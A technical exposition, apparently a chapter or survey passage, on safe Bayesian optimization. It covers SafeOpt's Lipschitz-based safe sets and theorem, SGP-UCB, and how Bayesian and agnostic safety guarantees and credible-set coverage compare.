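In the stimulator example, GP-UCB jumps to 5 mA because it may try any setting, however uncertain the outcome. SafeOpt, introduced by Sui and colleagues, uses the same agnostic confidence band but tries a setting only after the lower edge of the band shows that the setting is safe. Its safety theorem holds for every function within the norm bound, with the probability taken over the noise alone.

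### Certifying a setting from its neighbours

SafeOpt extends its safe set by means of a Lipschitz constant, a limit $L$ on the slope of $f$:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,d(x,x'),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two settings. Write $l_t(x)$ and $u_t(x)$ for the lower and upper edges of the band in round $t$. If the value at $x$ is at least $l_t(x)$, then the value at $x'$ is at least $l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x')$. The safe set in round $t$ collects every setting for which this bound reaches the threshold from some member of the previous safe set:

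$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \big\{x' \in D : l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\big\}.$$

For smooth kernels, the norm bound already implies a slope limit. With the squared-exponential kernel, Cauchy–Schwarz gives $|f(x)-f(x')| \le B\,|x-x'|/\ell$, so a user who knows $B$ can set $L = B/\ell$. Sui and colleagues nevertheless treat $L$ as a separate input.

At each setting, SafeOpt keeps the intersection of all the bands so far. The lower edge can then only rise and the upper edge can only fall, so no setting ever leaves the safe set. Seed settings start with the interval from $h$ to infinity because the user vouches that they are safe.

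### One round on five amplitudes

Suppose the stimulator has five amplitudes between 1 and 3 mA, the threshold is 0, and the seed set consists of 1 and 2 mA. Let the norm bound be 1.1, so that comfort changes by at most 1.1 per mA. The multiplier is again 2, purely for illustration. SafeOpt spends its first two trials on the seeds, whose intervals start out infinitely wide, and gets the familiar readings of 1.0 and 0.8. Round 3 begins like this:

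| Amplitude (mA) | Lower edge | Upper edge | Width | In safe set | Maximizer | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 0.40 | yes | yes | no |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.36 | 0.76 | yes | yes | no |
| 2.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | yes | yes | no |
| 2.5 | −0.28 | 1.34 | 1.62 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3.0 | −1.19 | 1.79 | 2.98 | no | no | no |

The lower edge of the band at 2.5 mA is below the threshold, so the simple band-only scheme would reject this setting. SafeOpt can certify it from 2 mA using the slope limit, because $0.60 - 1.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, which meets the threshold.

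SafeOpt has two kinds of candidate within the safe set. A maximizer is a setting that could still be the best, meaning its upper edge is at least the highest lower edge in the safe set, here 0.79. An expander is a setting that could enlarge the safe set if its value were as high as its upper edge. At 2.5 mA the upper edge is 1.34, and $1.34 - 0.55$ is above 0, so a good result there might certify 3 mA, which no other amplitude could do.

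SafeOpt then tries 2.5 mA, the candidate with the widest interval. If the reading is 0.5, the interval there shrinks to between 0.31 and 0.70. Since 0.70 is below 0.79, the setting is no longer a maximizer, but it remains an expander because $0.70 - 0.55$ is still positive. The lower edge of 0.31 is too low to certify 3 mA. In round 4, SafeOpt tries 1.5 mA, which now has the widest interval among the candidates.

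The expanders distinguish SafeOpt from a simpler method that Sui and colleagues call Safe-UCB. Safe-UCB runs GP-UCB inside the safe set, so it does not evaluate a mediocre setting at the boundary even if a better region lies beyond it.

### The reachable optimum

A safe algorithm cannot promise to find the best setting overall, since an unsafe region may separate it from the seeds. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting that a careful search could reach. If an algorithm knows $f$ to within $\epsilon$ on a set $S$, the slope limit lets it add the settings in

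$$R_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \big\{x \in D : f(x') - \epsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h \text{ for some } x' \in S\big\}.$$

Repeating this step from $S_0$ until it adds no new points gives the reachable set $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$. The benchmark $f^*_\epsilon$ is the highest value of $f$ on that set.

Suppose the true comfort is 1.0 at 1 mA, 0.8 at 2 mA and 0.5 at 2.5 mA. Then 3 mA lies outside the reachable set even for $\epsilon = 0$, because $0.5 - 0.55$ is negative. More readings will not change this, so SafeOpt will never try 3 mA, even if it is safe.

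Sui and colleagues write that no algorithm with accuracy $\epsilon$ could certify anything outside the reachable set. This is true of algorithms that use only the slope limit to move between settings, but the norm bound contains more information than the slope limit. Every function with those three values and a norm of at most 1.1 is at least 0.14 at 3 mA, so a method that used the norm bound in full could certify that setting. The reachable optimum is therefore a fair target for SafeOpt, but not a limit on all safe algorithms.

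### The theorem and its assumptions

Sui and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes the following:

- The set $D$ of settings is finite.
- The function satisfies $\|f\|_k \le B$ for the kernel that the algorithm uses.
- The function satisfies the slope limit $L$.
- The noise has mean zero given the history and never exceeds a known bound $\sigma$ in size.
- The seed set is not empty, and $f(x) \ge h$ for every setting in it.

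The algorithm must also use the agnostic multiplier $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ from Theorem 3 of Srinivas and colleagues. Let $\hat x_t$ be the setting in $S_t$ with the highest lower edge, which is the algorithm's recommendation if the user stops in round $t$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, both of these statements hold:

$$f(x_t) \ge h \quad\text{for all } t \ge 1,$$
$$f(\hat x_t) \ge f^*_\epsilon - \epsilon \quad\text{for all } t \ge t^*.$$

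The number $t^*$ is the first round that satisfies

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C_1\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\big)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $C_1$ is the constant from the regret bound for GP-UCB.

The size of the reachable set appears in this formula because the search proceeds in stages. While the safe set stays the same, the candidates' intervals shrink, for the same information-gain reason as in GP-UCB. Once they are all narrower than $\epsilon$, either the safe set grows or it already contains all of $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$. The safe set gains at least one setting each time it grows, so it can grow at most $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ times.

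In the five-amplitude example, with a noise bound of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.01$, the theorem's multiplier in round 3 is about 600 instead of 2. SafeOpt would then need several million readings at 1 mA before it could certify 1.5 mA. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and four reachable settings, $t^*$ is more than a trillion. The safety half of the theorem holds from the first round, but for any realistic number of trials it holds because the algorithm never leaves its seeds. As with GP-UCB, this is mostly a weakness of the 2010 band, and a narrower valid band would improve SafeOpt without any other change to the algorithm.

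### Why safety follows from the band

The safety proof is short and contains no probability. Berkenkamp and colleagues write it out as an induction over rounds. Suppose that the band contains $f$ at every setting and in every round. The settings in $S_0$ are safe by assumption. Now suppose that all settings in $S_{t-1}$ are safe, and take any $x'$ in $S_t$. By the definition of $S_t$, there is a setting $x$ in $S_{t-1}$ with

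$$h \;\le\; l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \;\le\; f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \;\le\; f(x').$$

The second inequality holds because the band contains $f(x)$, and the third follows from the slope limit. So $x'$ is safe, and since SafeOpt only tries settings in its safe set, every trial is safe. The failure probability $\delta$ comes entirely from the chance that the band does not contain $f$.

The setting $x$ in this argument may be one the algorithm has not measured. In the example, 1.5 mA belongs to the safe set before anyone has tried it, and the band's lower edge there may help to certify further settings. The band therefore has to hold at every setting, not only at those the algorithm measures.

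A single failure of the band can therefore invalidate the safety claim. Suppose the true comfort is 1.0 at 1 mA, 0.4 at 2 mA and −0.04 at 2.5 mA, values that a norm of 1.1 allows. An unlucky reading of 0.8 at 2 mA puts the lower edge there at 0.60, as in the table. SafeOpt then certifies and tries 2.5 mA, which leaves the patient worse off. Later readings at 2 mA can't undo the mistake, because SafeOpt never lowers a lower edge. It stops trying 2.5 mA only once readings there have brought the upper edge down, and the patient has to endure those trials.

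With a norm bound of 1.1, such a failure adds at most 2.2 per trial to GP-UCB's regret, which hardly affects the total over thousands of rounds. But a single unsafe trial makes the statement "every trial is safe" false.

However, a failed band does not always cause harm. Safety depends only on the lower edge being valid, so a function that rises above the upper edge misleads the search without compromising safety. And if the lower edge is too high at a setting where the function is far above the threshold, the settings it certifies may still be safe.

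### What the user has to supply

For a patient whose comfort function satisfies the assumptions, at most 1% of repeated runs would include an unsafe trial, however long the runs last. This guarantee holds for each patient separately, including the rare type that the reckless algorithm harmed every time in the example with one hundred functions. The theorem does not limit how far below the threshold an unsafe trial can fall.

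In return, the user must supply five things, and the data cannot be relied on to reveal an error in any of them before it does harm:

| Input | Role in the proof | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | defines the class of functions and the posterior | the true function may have a far larger norm than expected |
| Norm bound | sets the multiplier | a bound that is too small can make the band too narrow |
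| Slope limit | extends safety from one setting to the next | a limit that is too small certifies settings too far away |
| Noise bound | enters the posterior and the validity of the band | larger errors than expected can push the lower edge too high |
| Safe seeds | start the induction | the first trial may already be unsafe |

Sui and colleagues note that on a finite set of settings, $f$ automatically has *some* finite norm if the kernel is universal, meaning rich enough to approximate every continuous function. Knowing an upper bound on that norm is harder.

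The theorem also requires every seed to be safe, although the paper's problem statement requires only one safe setting in the seed set. If a clinician supplies ten settings and one is unsafe, the algorithm cannot tell which one to avoid and may start with it.

Sui and colleagues describe a variant that also certifies a setting when the lower edge of the band at that setting reaches the threshold. This makes the algorithm less sensitive to $L$, and in practice one can drop the slope limit. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that the algorithm is still safe without the limit. The proof is even simpler, since the band directly gives $f(x) \ge l_t(x) \ge h$ for every certified setting outside the seed set. However, it becomes difficult to prove that the algorithm explores everything it could safely reach.

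### Bayesian language and an agnostic theorem

The mismatch between the Bayesian wording of SafeOpt's abstract and its agnostic theorem recurs throughout the paper. The introduction says that SafeOpt models the unknown function as a sample from a GP. The problem statement then assumes a bounded norm, which it says "allows us to model" the function as a GP sample. It also assumes normal noise, which the theorem replaces with bounded noise. Only a remark on related work states outright that the guarantees hold "even in the agnostic (non-Bayesian) setting".

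If a user read the abstract literally and chose the much smaller Bayesian multiplier, the algorithm would look the same, but Theorem 1 would no longer apply.

In the main synthetic experiment, Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions from a zero-mean GP with a squared-exponential kernel, which matches the abstract's setting rather than the theorem's. The functions were defined on a 50 by 50 grid in the unit square. For each function, they picked 100 random safe points and used each as the only seed for a separate run. They ran SafeOpt and Safe-UCB for 100 rounds from each seed and compared both with unrestricted GP-UCB.

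SafeOpt came closer to the reachable optimum than Safe-UCB on average, because Safe-UCB sometimes neglected low-value points on the boundary and got stuck at a local optimum. GP-UCB found higher values than either because it could cross unsafe regions, but several of its samples were below the threshold. Such samples were very unlikely for the two safe methods.

This result supports the algorithm, but it is weak evidence for the agnostic claim. The histograms pool the samples from all 100 functions, so they estimate an average over the prior. They would not show whether a few unsafe samples were spread evenly over the functions or all came from one function on which the algorithm fails regularly. A test of the agnostic claim would fix a difficult function within the norm bound and repeat the run many times with fresh noise.

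Sui and colleagues also used the Bayesian model to set the slope limit in the experiment, estimating it from the gradients of several functions drawn from the same GP. No single limit holds for the slopes of all functions drawn from a GP with this kernel, so the estimate can be too small for some of the test functions. The theorem does not cover those functions, even though they were drawn from the GP.

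The second main test used data from rats with spinal cord injuries. An electrode array had stimulated the rats' spines, and the response was the electrical activity recorded in their leg muscles. Good electrode configurations produce a strong response, while bad ones hinder rehabilitation and are often painful. Each configuration is a four-dimensional point giving the positions of the cathode and anode. Sui and colleagues fitted a squared-exponential kernel to 351 stimulations with 126 different configurations, then ran each algorithm for 300 rounds.

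GP-UCB soon chose a configuration below the threshold. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set safely, and their choices had a clearly better average response than GP-UCB's. The two safe methods did about equally well, so this test shows the value of the safe set more than the value of expanders. A test on film ratings had similar results.

The rat data make the problem more realistic but leave out part of its difficulty. A kernel fitted to recorded stimulations uses responses to harmful configurations as well as good ones, whereas a clinician with a new patient would have to choose the kernel before seeing any such responses.

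### Several constraints and an adversary

Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to several constraint functions $g_1,\dots,g_q$, each of which must stay at or above zero. The extended algorithm certifies a setting only if every constraint passes the slope test there, though the test may use a different neighbour for each constraint.

The proof combines the performance function and the constraints into one function $F(x,i)$, where $i = 0$ selects performance and $i = 1,\dots,q$ selects a constraint. The norm bound applies to $F$ as a whole. If the kernel models the individual functions as unrelated, the squared norm of $F$ is the sum of their squared norms, so four functions with norm 1 each need a bound of 2.

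Berkenkamp and colleagues also replaced the multiplier with one based on the work of Chowdhury and Gopalan:

$$B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_{(t-1)(q+1)} + 1 + \log(1/\delta)}.$$

The information gain counts $q+1$ readings per trial because every trial measures all the functions. The noise only has to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, so normal noise is allowed again. For a single function, the new multiplier is about 26, compared with 1,530 from the 2010 formula for the same numbers.

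With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the noise, no trial violates any of the constraints. Berkenkamp and colleagues stress that the underlying band requires no probabilistic assumption about $F$, which an adversary could even choose, as long as its norm is within the bound. In the example with one hundred functions, an adversary would pick function 100, and the Bayesian figure of 99% would be worthless. An agnostic guarantee would still hold, even if the adversary knew the algorithm, as long as the adversary chose the function before the run and could not change it in response to the readings.

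A safety theorem covers only the quantities that the user has specified as constraints, whatever probability the user chooses. In one of the researchers' experiments, the algorithm tuned a position controller for a small quadrotor drone, and at first the only constraint was on how well the drone followed its target. Very aggressive controllers satisfied this constraint but amplified measurement noise, and the researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash. They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's angular velocity, and the algorithm stopped expanding its safe set before it reached the dangerous controllers.

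For the flights, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the multiplier to 2 by hand, a practical shortcut that, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, invalidates the guarantee. They also fixed the kernel's lengthscales in advance, since fitting them to the algorithm's own data could make the band miss the true function. They justify this by treating the kernel as a prior "in the true Bayesian sense", which again mixes the two vocabularies, because their theorem has no prior.

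The same paper extends the guarantee to contexts, which are conditions that the algorithm observes but does not choose, such as a robot's battery level. The theorem then also assumes that every context that occurs has at least one setting already certified for it. In the drone experiments, the context was flying speed, and data from a circle flown at 1 metre per second helped the algorithm find safe controllers for speeds up to 1.8 metres per second.

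### Continuous domains without a slope limit

SafeOpt needs a finite set of settings because its proof relies on counting how often the safe set can grow. The safety argument doesn't require this, because the agnostic band covers all settings at once without a union bound. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) uses this in an algorithm that works directly on continuous domains and needs no slope limit.

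Their algorithm certifies a setting as safe when the lower edge of the confidence band at that setting is above the threshold. To choose the next trial, it computes how much a reading at a safe setting $x$ is expected to reduce uncertainty, measured by entropy, about whether another setting $z$ is above the threshold. It compares the largest such reduction with the information that a trial would give about the height of the safe optimum, and runs the trial with the higher score. This criterion takes the noise level into account, whereas SafeOpt uses only the width of the band and so can waste trials at settings where the readings are very noisy.

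The safety result in the 2024 preprint by Bottero and colleagues rests on the agnostic assumption that the combined performance and constraint function has an RKHS norm of at most $B$, and it uses the multiplier from Chowdhury and Gopalan. The abstract makes the method sound Bayesian, saying that it "exploits solely the GP posterior" and requires no additional hyperparameters. However, the posterior alone determines the safe set only after the user has chosen the multiplier, and a valid multiplier depends on $B$. Removing the slope limit therefore eliminates one input that is hard to specify, but the method still depends on the other, $B$.

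The safety lemma applies to continuous domains, but the preprint proves only for finite ones that the algorithm eventually certifies the whole reachable set. Because there is no slope limit to define this set, the preprint redefines it as the settings that every GP posterior with a valid band and small enough uncertainty would certify, step by step from the seed.

As in the original SafeOpt paper, one group of experiments used functions drawn from a GP. Over 50 draws, the new algorithm and SafeOpt had about the same rate of unsafe trials, several hundred times lower than that of an unconstrained search. For another experiment, Bottero and colleagues built a function that comes very close to the threshold between the seed and the safe optimum. SafeOpt took longer to get past this region when its slope limit was either too low or too high, while the new algorithm had no such limit to tune.

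The norm bound has been harder to drop. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that most safe Bayesian optimization algorithms still assume a known bound, although it remains unclear how to obtain the norm of an unknown function reliably.

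## Safety guarantees averaged over a prior

A designer who accepts a GP prior does not need a norm bound or a slope limit, and the multiplier stays in single digits for any realistic run. But the safety probability becomes an average over functions drawn from the prior. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on where the prior comes from and how the resulting band behaves on the actual function.

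### A safe GP-UCB in two phases

SGP-UCB, a safe version of GP-UCB, is the Bayesian counterpart to SafeOpt. Amani and colleagues analyse it in the full version of *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020). The algorithm maximizes a payoff function $f$ while keeping a separate constraint function $g$ at or above $h$. Both functions are drawn from GPs with known kernels, the set $D$ of settings is finite, and every trial returns a noisy reading of each function.

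In the first phase, which lasts $T'$ rounds, SGP-UCB picks settings at random from the seed set. In the second phase, it computes a band for each function and certifies the settings where the lower edge of the band for $g$ is at least $h$. Among these it tries the one with the highest upper edge for $f$. Both bands use the multiplier $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ with

$$\beta_t = 2\log\!\left(\frac{2\,|D|\,t^2\pi^2}{6\,\delta}\right),$$

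which is the Bayesian value of Srinivas and colleagues with an extra factor of 2 for the second function. With 100 settings and $\delta = 0.01$, the multiplier in round 500 is 6.8.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draws of $f$ and $g$ and the noise, both bands hold at every setting in every round. Safety then follows from the lower edge of the band for $g$, as it did for SafeOpt.

The regret bound is harder to prove. Amani and colleagues compare SGP-UCB with $x^*$, the best setting among those where $g$ exceeds the threshold $h$ by at least $\epsilon$. The algorithm can compete with $x^*$ only after it has certified that $x^*$ is safe. If the confidence bands contain $g$, the lower edge at $x^*$ is at least $h + \epsilon - 2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{g,t-1}(x^*)$, where $\sigma_{g,t-1}$ is the posterior standard deviation of $g$. The first phase therefore has to reduce this standard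 deviation to $\epsilon/(2\sqrt{\beta_t})$ at $x^*$, even though it may never try that setting.

This is easy if the constraint is simple. If $g$ is a straight line, readings at 1 and 2 mA determine it at 5 mA too. More generally, suppose that the kernel for $g$ describes functions built from $d_g$ features. The seed set then needs at least $d_g$ settings whose feature vectors are linearly independent. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\varphi(x)\varphi(x)^\top$ over the seeds, where $\varphi(x)$ is the feature vector; it is small if the seeds say little about some combination of features. Amani and colleagues set

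$$T' = \max\!\left(\frac{8\sigma^2\beta_T}{\lambda\,\epsilon^2},\; \frac{8}{\lambda}\log\frac{d_g}{\delta}\right)$$

and prove that, for large enough $T$ and with probability at least $1-3\delta$,

$$R_T \le G\,T' + \sqrt{C_1\,T\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T}.$$

Here $G$ is a high-probability upper bound on the difference between the best and worst payoff. The first term is the regret from the random phase, and the second is the usual regret of GP-UCB. This was the first sublinear regret bound for safe optimization with GPs.

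The squared-exponential kernel has infinitely many features, so Amani and colleagues approximate it with a finite number. The approximation doubles the first expression for $T'$ and requires on the order of $(d + \log(T/\epsilon))^d$ seeds in $d$ dimensions. With this larger seed set, SGP-UCB can reach a best setting that an unsafe region separates from the seeds, because it doesn't have to expand its safe set step by step, as SafeOpt does.

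The constants are far from practical. The experiments used squared-exponential kernels, 100 settings in a disc, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 500 rounds. For these values, the formula requires a first phase of more than 73,000 rounds. Amani and colleagues instead ended the phase once the safe set had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at the latest. With this shortcut, the regret bound no longer applies, but the safety guarantee still does because it holds for any $T'$.

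Across 30 simulated problems, SGP-UCB had lower regret than SafeOpt's multi-constraint version when the seed set was large, but did poorly when it was small. A variant of SGP-UCB without the first phase had almost linear regret. The published comparison measured regret but not unsafe trials, so it does not test the safety probability.

### A failure bound for a fixed number of trials

In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) aim to learn a model of a system rather than find its best setting. Their method is meant for machines such as combustion engines and gas turbines, which some measurements would damage. It separates safe from unsafe regions with a GP classifier and chooses informative measurements with an entropy criterion. They prove an upper bound on the probability of failure and test the method on holding up an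 inverted pendulum.

For ordinary GP regression, a bound of this kind takes one line. Suppose an algorithm makes $n$ trials, each at a setting where the posterior mean of $g$ exceeds $h$ by at least $\nu$ posterior standard deviations. Given the readings so far, the next trial is unsafe with probability at most $1-\Phi(\nu)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Adding up the trials gives

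$$\Pr[\text{at least one unsafe trial}] \le n\,\big(1-\Phi(\nu)\big).$$

For 100 trials and a limit of 1%, $\nu = 3.72$ is enough. The bound does not depend on the total number of settings because it covers only those the algorithm tries, as in the lemma behind Theorem 2 of Srinivas and colleagues.

### The film test

All these statements assume that the function is drawn from the prior. In one of SafeOpt's experiments, this is close to literally true. Sui and colleagues used the MovieLens-100k data to recommend films without suggesting any that the user would dislike. The data contain ratings from 1 to 5 by 943 users, covering 1,682 films.

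They first set aside some users for training. From the training ratings, they computed 20 numbers for each film and 20 for each user, such that the inner product of the two vectors approximates the user's rating of the film. They then fitted a normal distribution, with mean vector $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, to the vectors of the training users. This distribution served as the prior for a new user. If $v_i$ is the vector of film $i$, the new user's ratings form a GP with mean $v_i^\top m$ and kernel

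$$k(i,j) = v_i^\top \Sigma\, v_j.$$

The kernel therefore encodes how strongly opinions on two films correlate in the population. The safety threshold was the mean of all ratings, and the algorithms could recommend only films that the user had rated. For one user, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. SafeOpt's first four recommendations, including *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*, all scored above the threshold, but unrestricted GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it. Over runs of 300 recommendations, SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe one.

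Averaging over functions is appropriate here. If the fitted prior is accurate and the algorithm uses a valid Bayesian multiplier, at most 1% of new users will ever see an unsafe recommendation. The operator can check this figure in advance by running the algorithm on users who were not in the training set. Pooling results over many users is the right test of a Bayesian theorem, although it was weak evidence for SafeOpt's agnostic one. An agnostic guarantee would also protect viewers with rare tastes, but everyone else would wait longer for good recommendations.

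The prior doesn't have to match the population exactly. If no kind of user is more than $M$ times as common among new users as under the prior, the true failure rate is at most $M\delta$, because the new average gives each user at most $M$ times the old weight. For example, suppose a service has a 1% failure rate under the prior. If teenagers are three times as common among its new users as the prior assumes, and no other group is underestimated by more, the true rate is at most 3%. However, a normal prior may badly underestimate how common very unusual tastes are, which would make $M$ large.

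The average can also hide a small group that fares much worse, as in the example with one hundred functions. This may be tolerable for films, but a hospital would probably want a separate guarantee for each group.

### A single reactor or patient

The spinal cord test in the same paper has no such population. Its kernel describes how responses vary across electrode configurations, not across patients. The same difficulty is clearer for a chemical reactor of a new design, because only one exists and there are no earlier reactors from which to estimate a prior.

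In such cases, 99% expresses the designer's degree of belief, though it can still be connected to frequencies. If a designer works on many different systems over a career, with a well-judged prior for each, about 1% of them or fewer will fail. This is a reasonable standard for someone who can absorb an occasional failure, such as an insurer. But the owner of one reactor has little use for an average over other people's reactors, and a failure would expose a bad prior too late to prevent the damage.

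Even when a population exists, it may not be clear which one to use. A patient shares a diagnosis with one group of people, an age with another and an implant with a third, and each group could lead to a different prior and hence a different safe set. With an agnostic guarantee, the user has to choose a norm bound instead of a population, and that is no easier for a patient nobody has measured.

### Probability given the readings

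The Bayesian statement has another advantage, which doesn't depend on populations. It applies to the readings the user has actually seen, whereas an agnostic probability is an average over all the readings that might have occurred. That average can be misleading once the data are known.

Suppose each reading has an error of +1 or −1 with equal probability. A clinician takes two readings at one amplitude and uses their average as a lower bound on the true comfort. The bound fails only if both errors are +1, so the agnostic guarantee is that it is valid with probability 75%, whatever the true comfort is. But if the two readings differ, the errors cancel and the average is exactly right. If the readings agree, the errors are both +1 or both −1, so the bound is valid only half the time and the clinician should not rely on the 75%.

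A posterior probability never has this problem if the prior is right. In SGP-UCB with $\delta = 0.01$, given any set of readings from the first 99 rounds, the probability that either band fails anywhere in round 100 is less than one in a million. A doctor can therefore use a patient's own record to answer whether the next trial is safe for that patient.

The guarantee depends on the prior being right, but the calculation is just as reassuring when the readings discredit the prior. In the stimulator example with a lengthscale of 1 mA, suppose the comfort readings were 1.0 at 1 mA and −3.0 at 1.1 mA. Under the prior, a difference this large is 23 standard deviations from zero. A sensible clinician would conclude that the model is wrong, yet the posterior standard deviation would be the same as if the two readings had been equal.

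### What a 95% region does at one function

The Bayesian band is correct on average over the prior. Its coverage for a particular function is how often it contains that function when the noise varies. A 95% credible set is a region with 95% posterior probability.

For models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, a 95% credible set has coverage of about 95% under mild conditions, once the sample is large relative to the number of parameters (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). The film test is close to this case, since it describes each user with 20 numbers. The theorem can fail for a GP with a squared-exponential or Matérn kernel, which has infinitely many parameters.

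Cox (1993), in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, studied smooth functions with a Gaussian prior and noisy readings at $n$ evenly spaced points. The coverage of Bayesian credible regions tends to be a little higher than the stated level. Yet for almost every function drawn from the prior, coverage also falls below any given positive number at infinitely many sample sizes.

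Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, traced the cause in a simpler model. Write the function as a sum of basis functions, such as sine waves, with coefficients $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ The data consist of one noisy reading of each coefficient, with noise variance $1/n$, and the prior variance of $\theta_i$ falls like $1/i^a$ for some $a > 1$. Let $T_n$ be the squared distance between the function and the posterior mean. Under the posterior,

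$$T_n = C_n + \sqrt{D_n}\,Z_n,$$

where $Z_n$ is approximately standard normal. For a fixed function, with only the noise random,

$$T_n = C_n + \sqrt{F_n}\,U_n(\theta) + \sqrt{G_n}\,V_n,$$

where $V_n$ comes from the noise and is approximately standard normal. The term $U_n(\theta)$ depends on the function and the sample size but not on the noise. For large $n$, the variances satisfy $D_n \approx F_n + G_n$. Part of what the Bayesian calculation treats as random is therefore, for any one function, a constant bias that repeating the experiment does not remove.

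At any one large sample size $n$, $U_n$ is approximately standard normal when the function is drawn from the prior. But for almost every function, $U_n$ takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values as $n$ grows. When $U_n$ is large and positive, the function lies outside the credible set in nearly every repetition.

Freedman's formulas also show how much this matters in practice. For once-integrated Brownian motion, a standard prior for smooth functions with $a = 4$, the share $F_n/D_n$ tends to 5/96, or about 5%. The coverage of a 95% credible ball is then about 95.4% for a function with $U_n = 0$, 89% if $U_n = 2$ and 98% if $U_n = -2$. Averaged over the prior, it is exactly 95%. Coverage falls below 50% only if $U_n$ exceeds 7.2, which has a prior probability of less than one in a trillion at any given large sample size. Cox's failures are certain to occur eventually as the sample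 grows, but they will almost never occur in an actual experiment if the function really is drawn from this prior.

The disagreement is weaker still if the prior variances fall exponentially, as they roughly do for very smooth kernels. Freedman proved that, in this case, the probability over draws from the prior that the two distributions of $T_n$ differ noticeably tends to zero.

### Functions rougher or smoother than the prior

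Far more serious failures occur when the function does not resemble a draw from the prior. Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*, worked out when they do. Their prior gives the $i$-th coefficient a variance of $i^{-1-2\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means smoother draws. The true function has smoothness $\beta$ in the sense that

$$\|\theta\|_\beta^2 = \sum_{i=1}^\infty i^{2\beta}\theta_i^2$$

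is finite. The coverage of a credible ball around the posterior mean, at any fixed level such as 95%, then behaves as follows when $n$ grows:

| Smoothness of the prior | Coverage of the credible ball |
|---|---|
| $\alpha < \beta$ (prior rougher than the function) | tends to 1, uniformly over all functions with $\|\theta\|_\beta \le 1$ |
| $\alpha = \beta$ | tends to 1 for each fixed function, but can tend to any value in $[0,1)$ if the function changes with $n$ while its norm stays bounded |
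| $\alpha > \beta$ (prior smoother than the function) | tends to 0 for some fixed functions |

The user can also shift the boundary by multiplying all prior standard deviations by a factor $\tau_n$. When the coefficients are observed directly, the critical order of $\tau_n$ is $n^{(\alpha-\tilde\beta)/(1+2\tilde\beta)}$, where $\tilde\beta = \min(\beta, 1+2\alpha)$. Coverage tends to 1 uniformly if $\tau_n$ is of larger order, but tends to 0 along some sequence of functions with bounded norm if $\tau_n$ is of smaller order.

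Too smooth a prior pulls the estimate too strongly towards smooth functions, which puts the ball in the wrong place, and it also makes the ball too small. More data do not fix this, because the bias shrinks more slowly than the ball. Too rough a prior gives a coverage of nearly 100% instead of 95%, but the ball is still of the right order of magnitude, so it is much safer to err on the rough side.

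A surprising consequence for agnostic guarantees is that the ordinary credible ball, without any enlargement, eventually covers functions in this prior's RKHS almost always. The squared RKHS norm is $\sum_i i^{1+2\alpha}\theta_i^2$, so these functions have smoothness $\beta = \alpha + 1/2$. They are half a derivative smoother than the prior's draws, which puts them in the first row of the table.

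A safe algorithm, however, needs the function's value at particular settings, not its average distance from an estimate. For credible intervals around a single linear feature of the function, Knapik and colleagues found the boundary at $\alpha = \beta - 1/2$, exactly where the RKHS lies. For each fixed function in the RKHS, coverage is eventually at least the stated level. But there are also sequences of functions with bounded norm along which coverage stays below any chosen level, so no single sample size is large enough for the whole class. This fits the earlier finding that an agnostic multiplier has to grow with the norm bound.

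These results all concern large samples from experiments planned in advance. A safe algorithm has few readings, chooses its settings using earlier noisy readings, and can cause harm as early as its second trial. The asymptotic results give a reason to avoid a prior that is too smooth, but they cannot guarantee that a particular trial is safe.

Baek and Papagiannouli (2024), in *Frequentist Coverage of Bayes Posteriors in Nonlinear Inverse Problems with Gaussian Priors*, proved conservative coverage for a class of nonlinear problems that includes fluid flow through underground rock. Their proof requires smoothness assumptions and a compatibility condition between the prior and the likelihood.

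### When the kernel settings are unknown

The stimulator example shows how much difference a prior over unknown kernel settings can make. Suppose that lengthscales of 0.5 mA and 1 mA are equally likely before the readings of 1.0 at 1 mA and 0.8 at 2 mA:

| Lengthscale | Probability given the readings | Mean at 1.5 mA | Standard deviation at 1.5 mA | Probability that 1.5 mA is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
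| 1 mA | 60% | 0.98 | 0.19 | about 1 in 8 million |
| 0.5 mA | 40% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 5.5% |

The overall probability that 1.5 mA is unsafe is 2.2%. A common shortcut is to pick the lengthscale that fits the data best and treat it as known. Here that lengthscale is 1 mA, which gives a risk of one in 8 million. The two readings are 1 mA apart, so they provide little information about how fast comfort can change over 0.5 mA, and the shortcut ignores that uncertainty.

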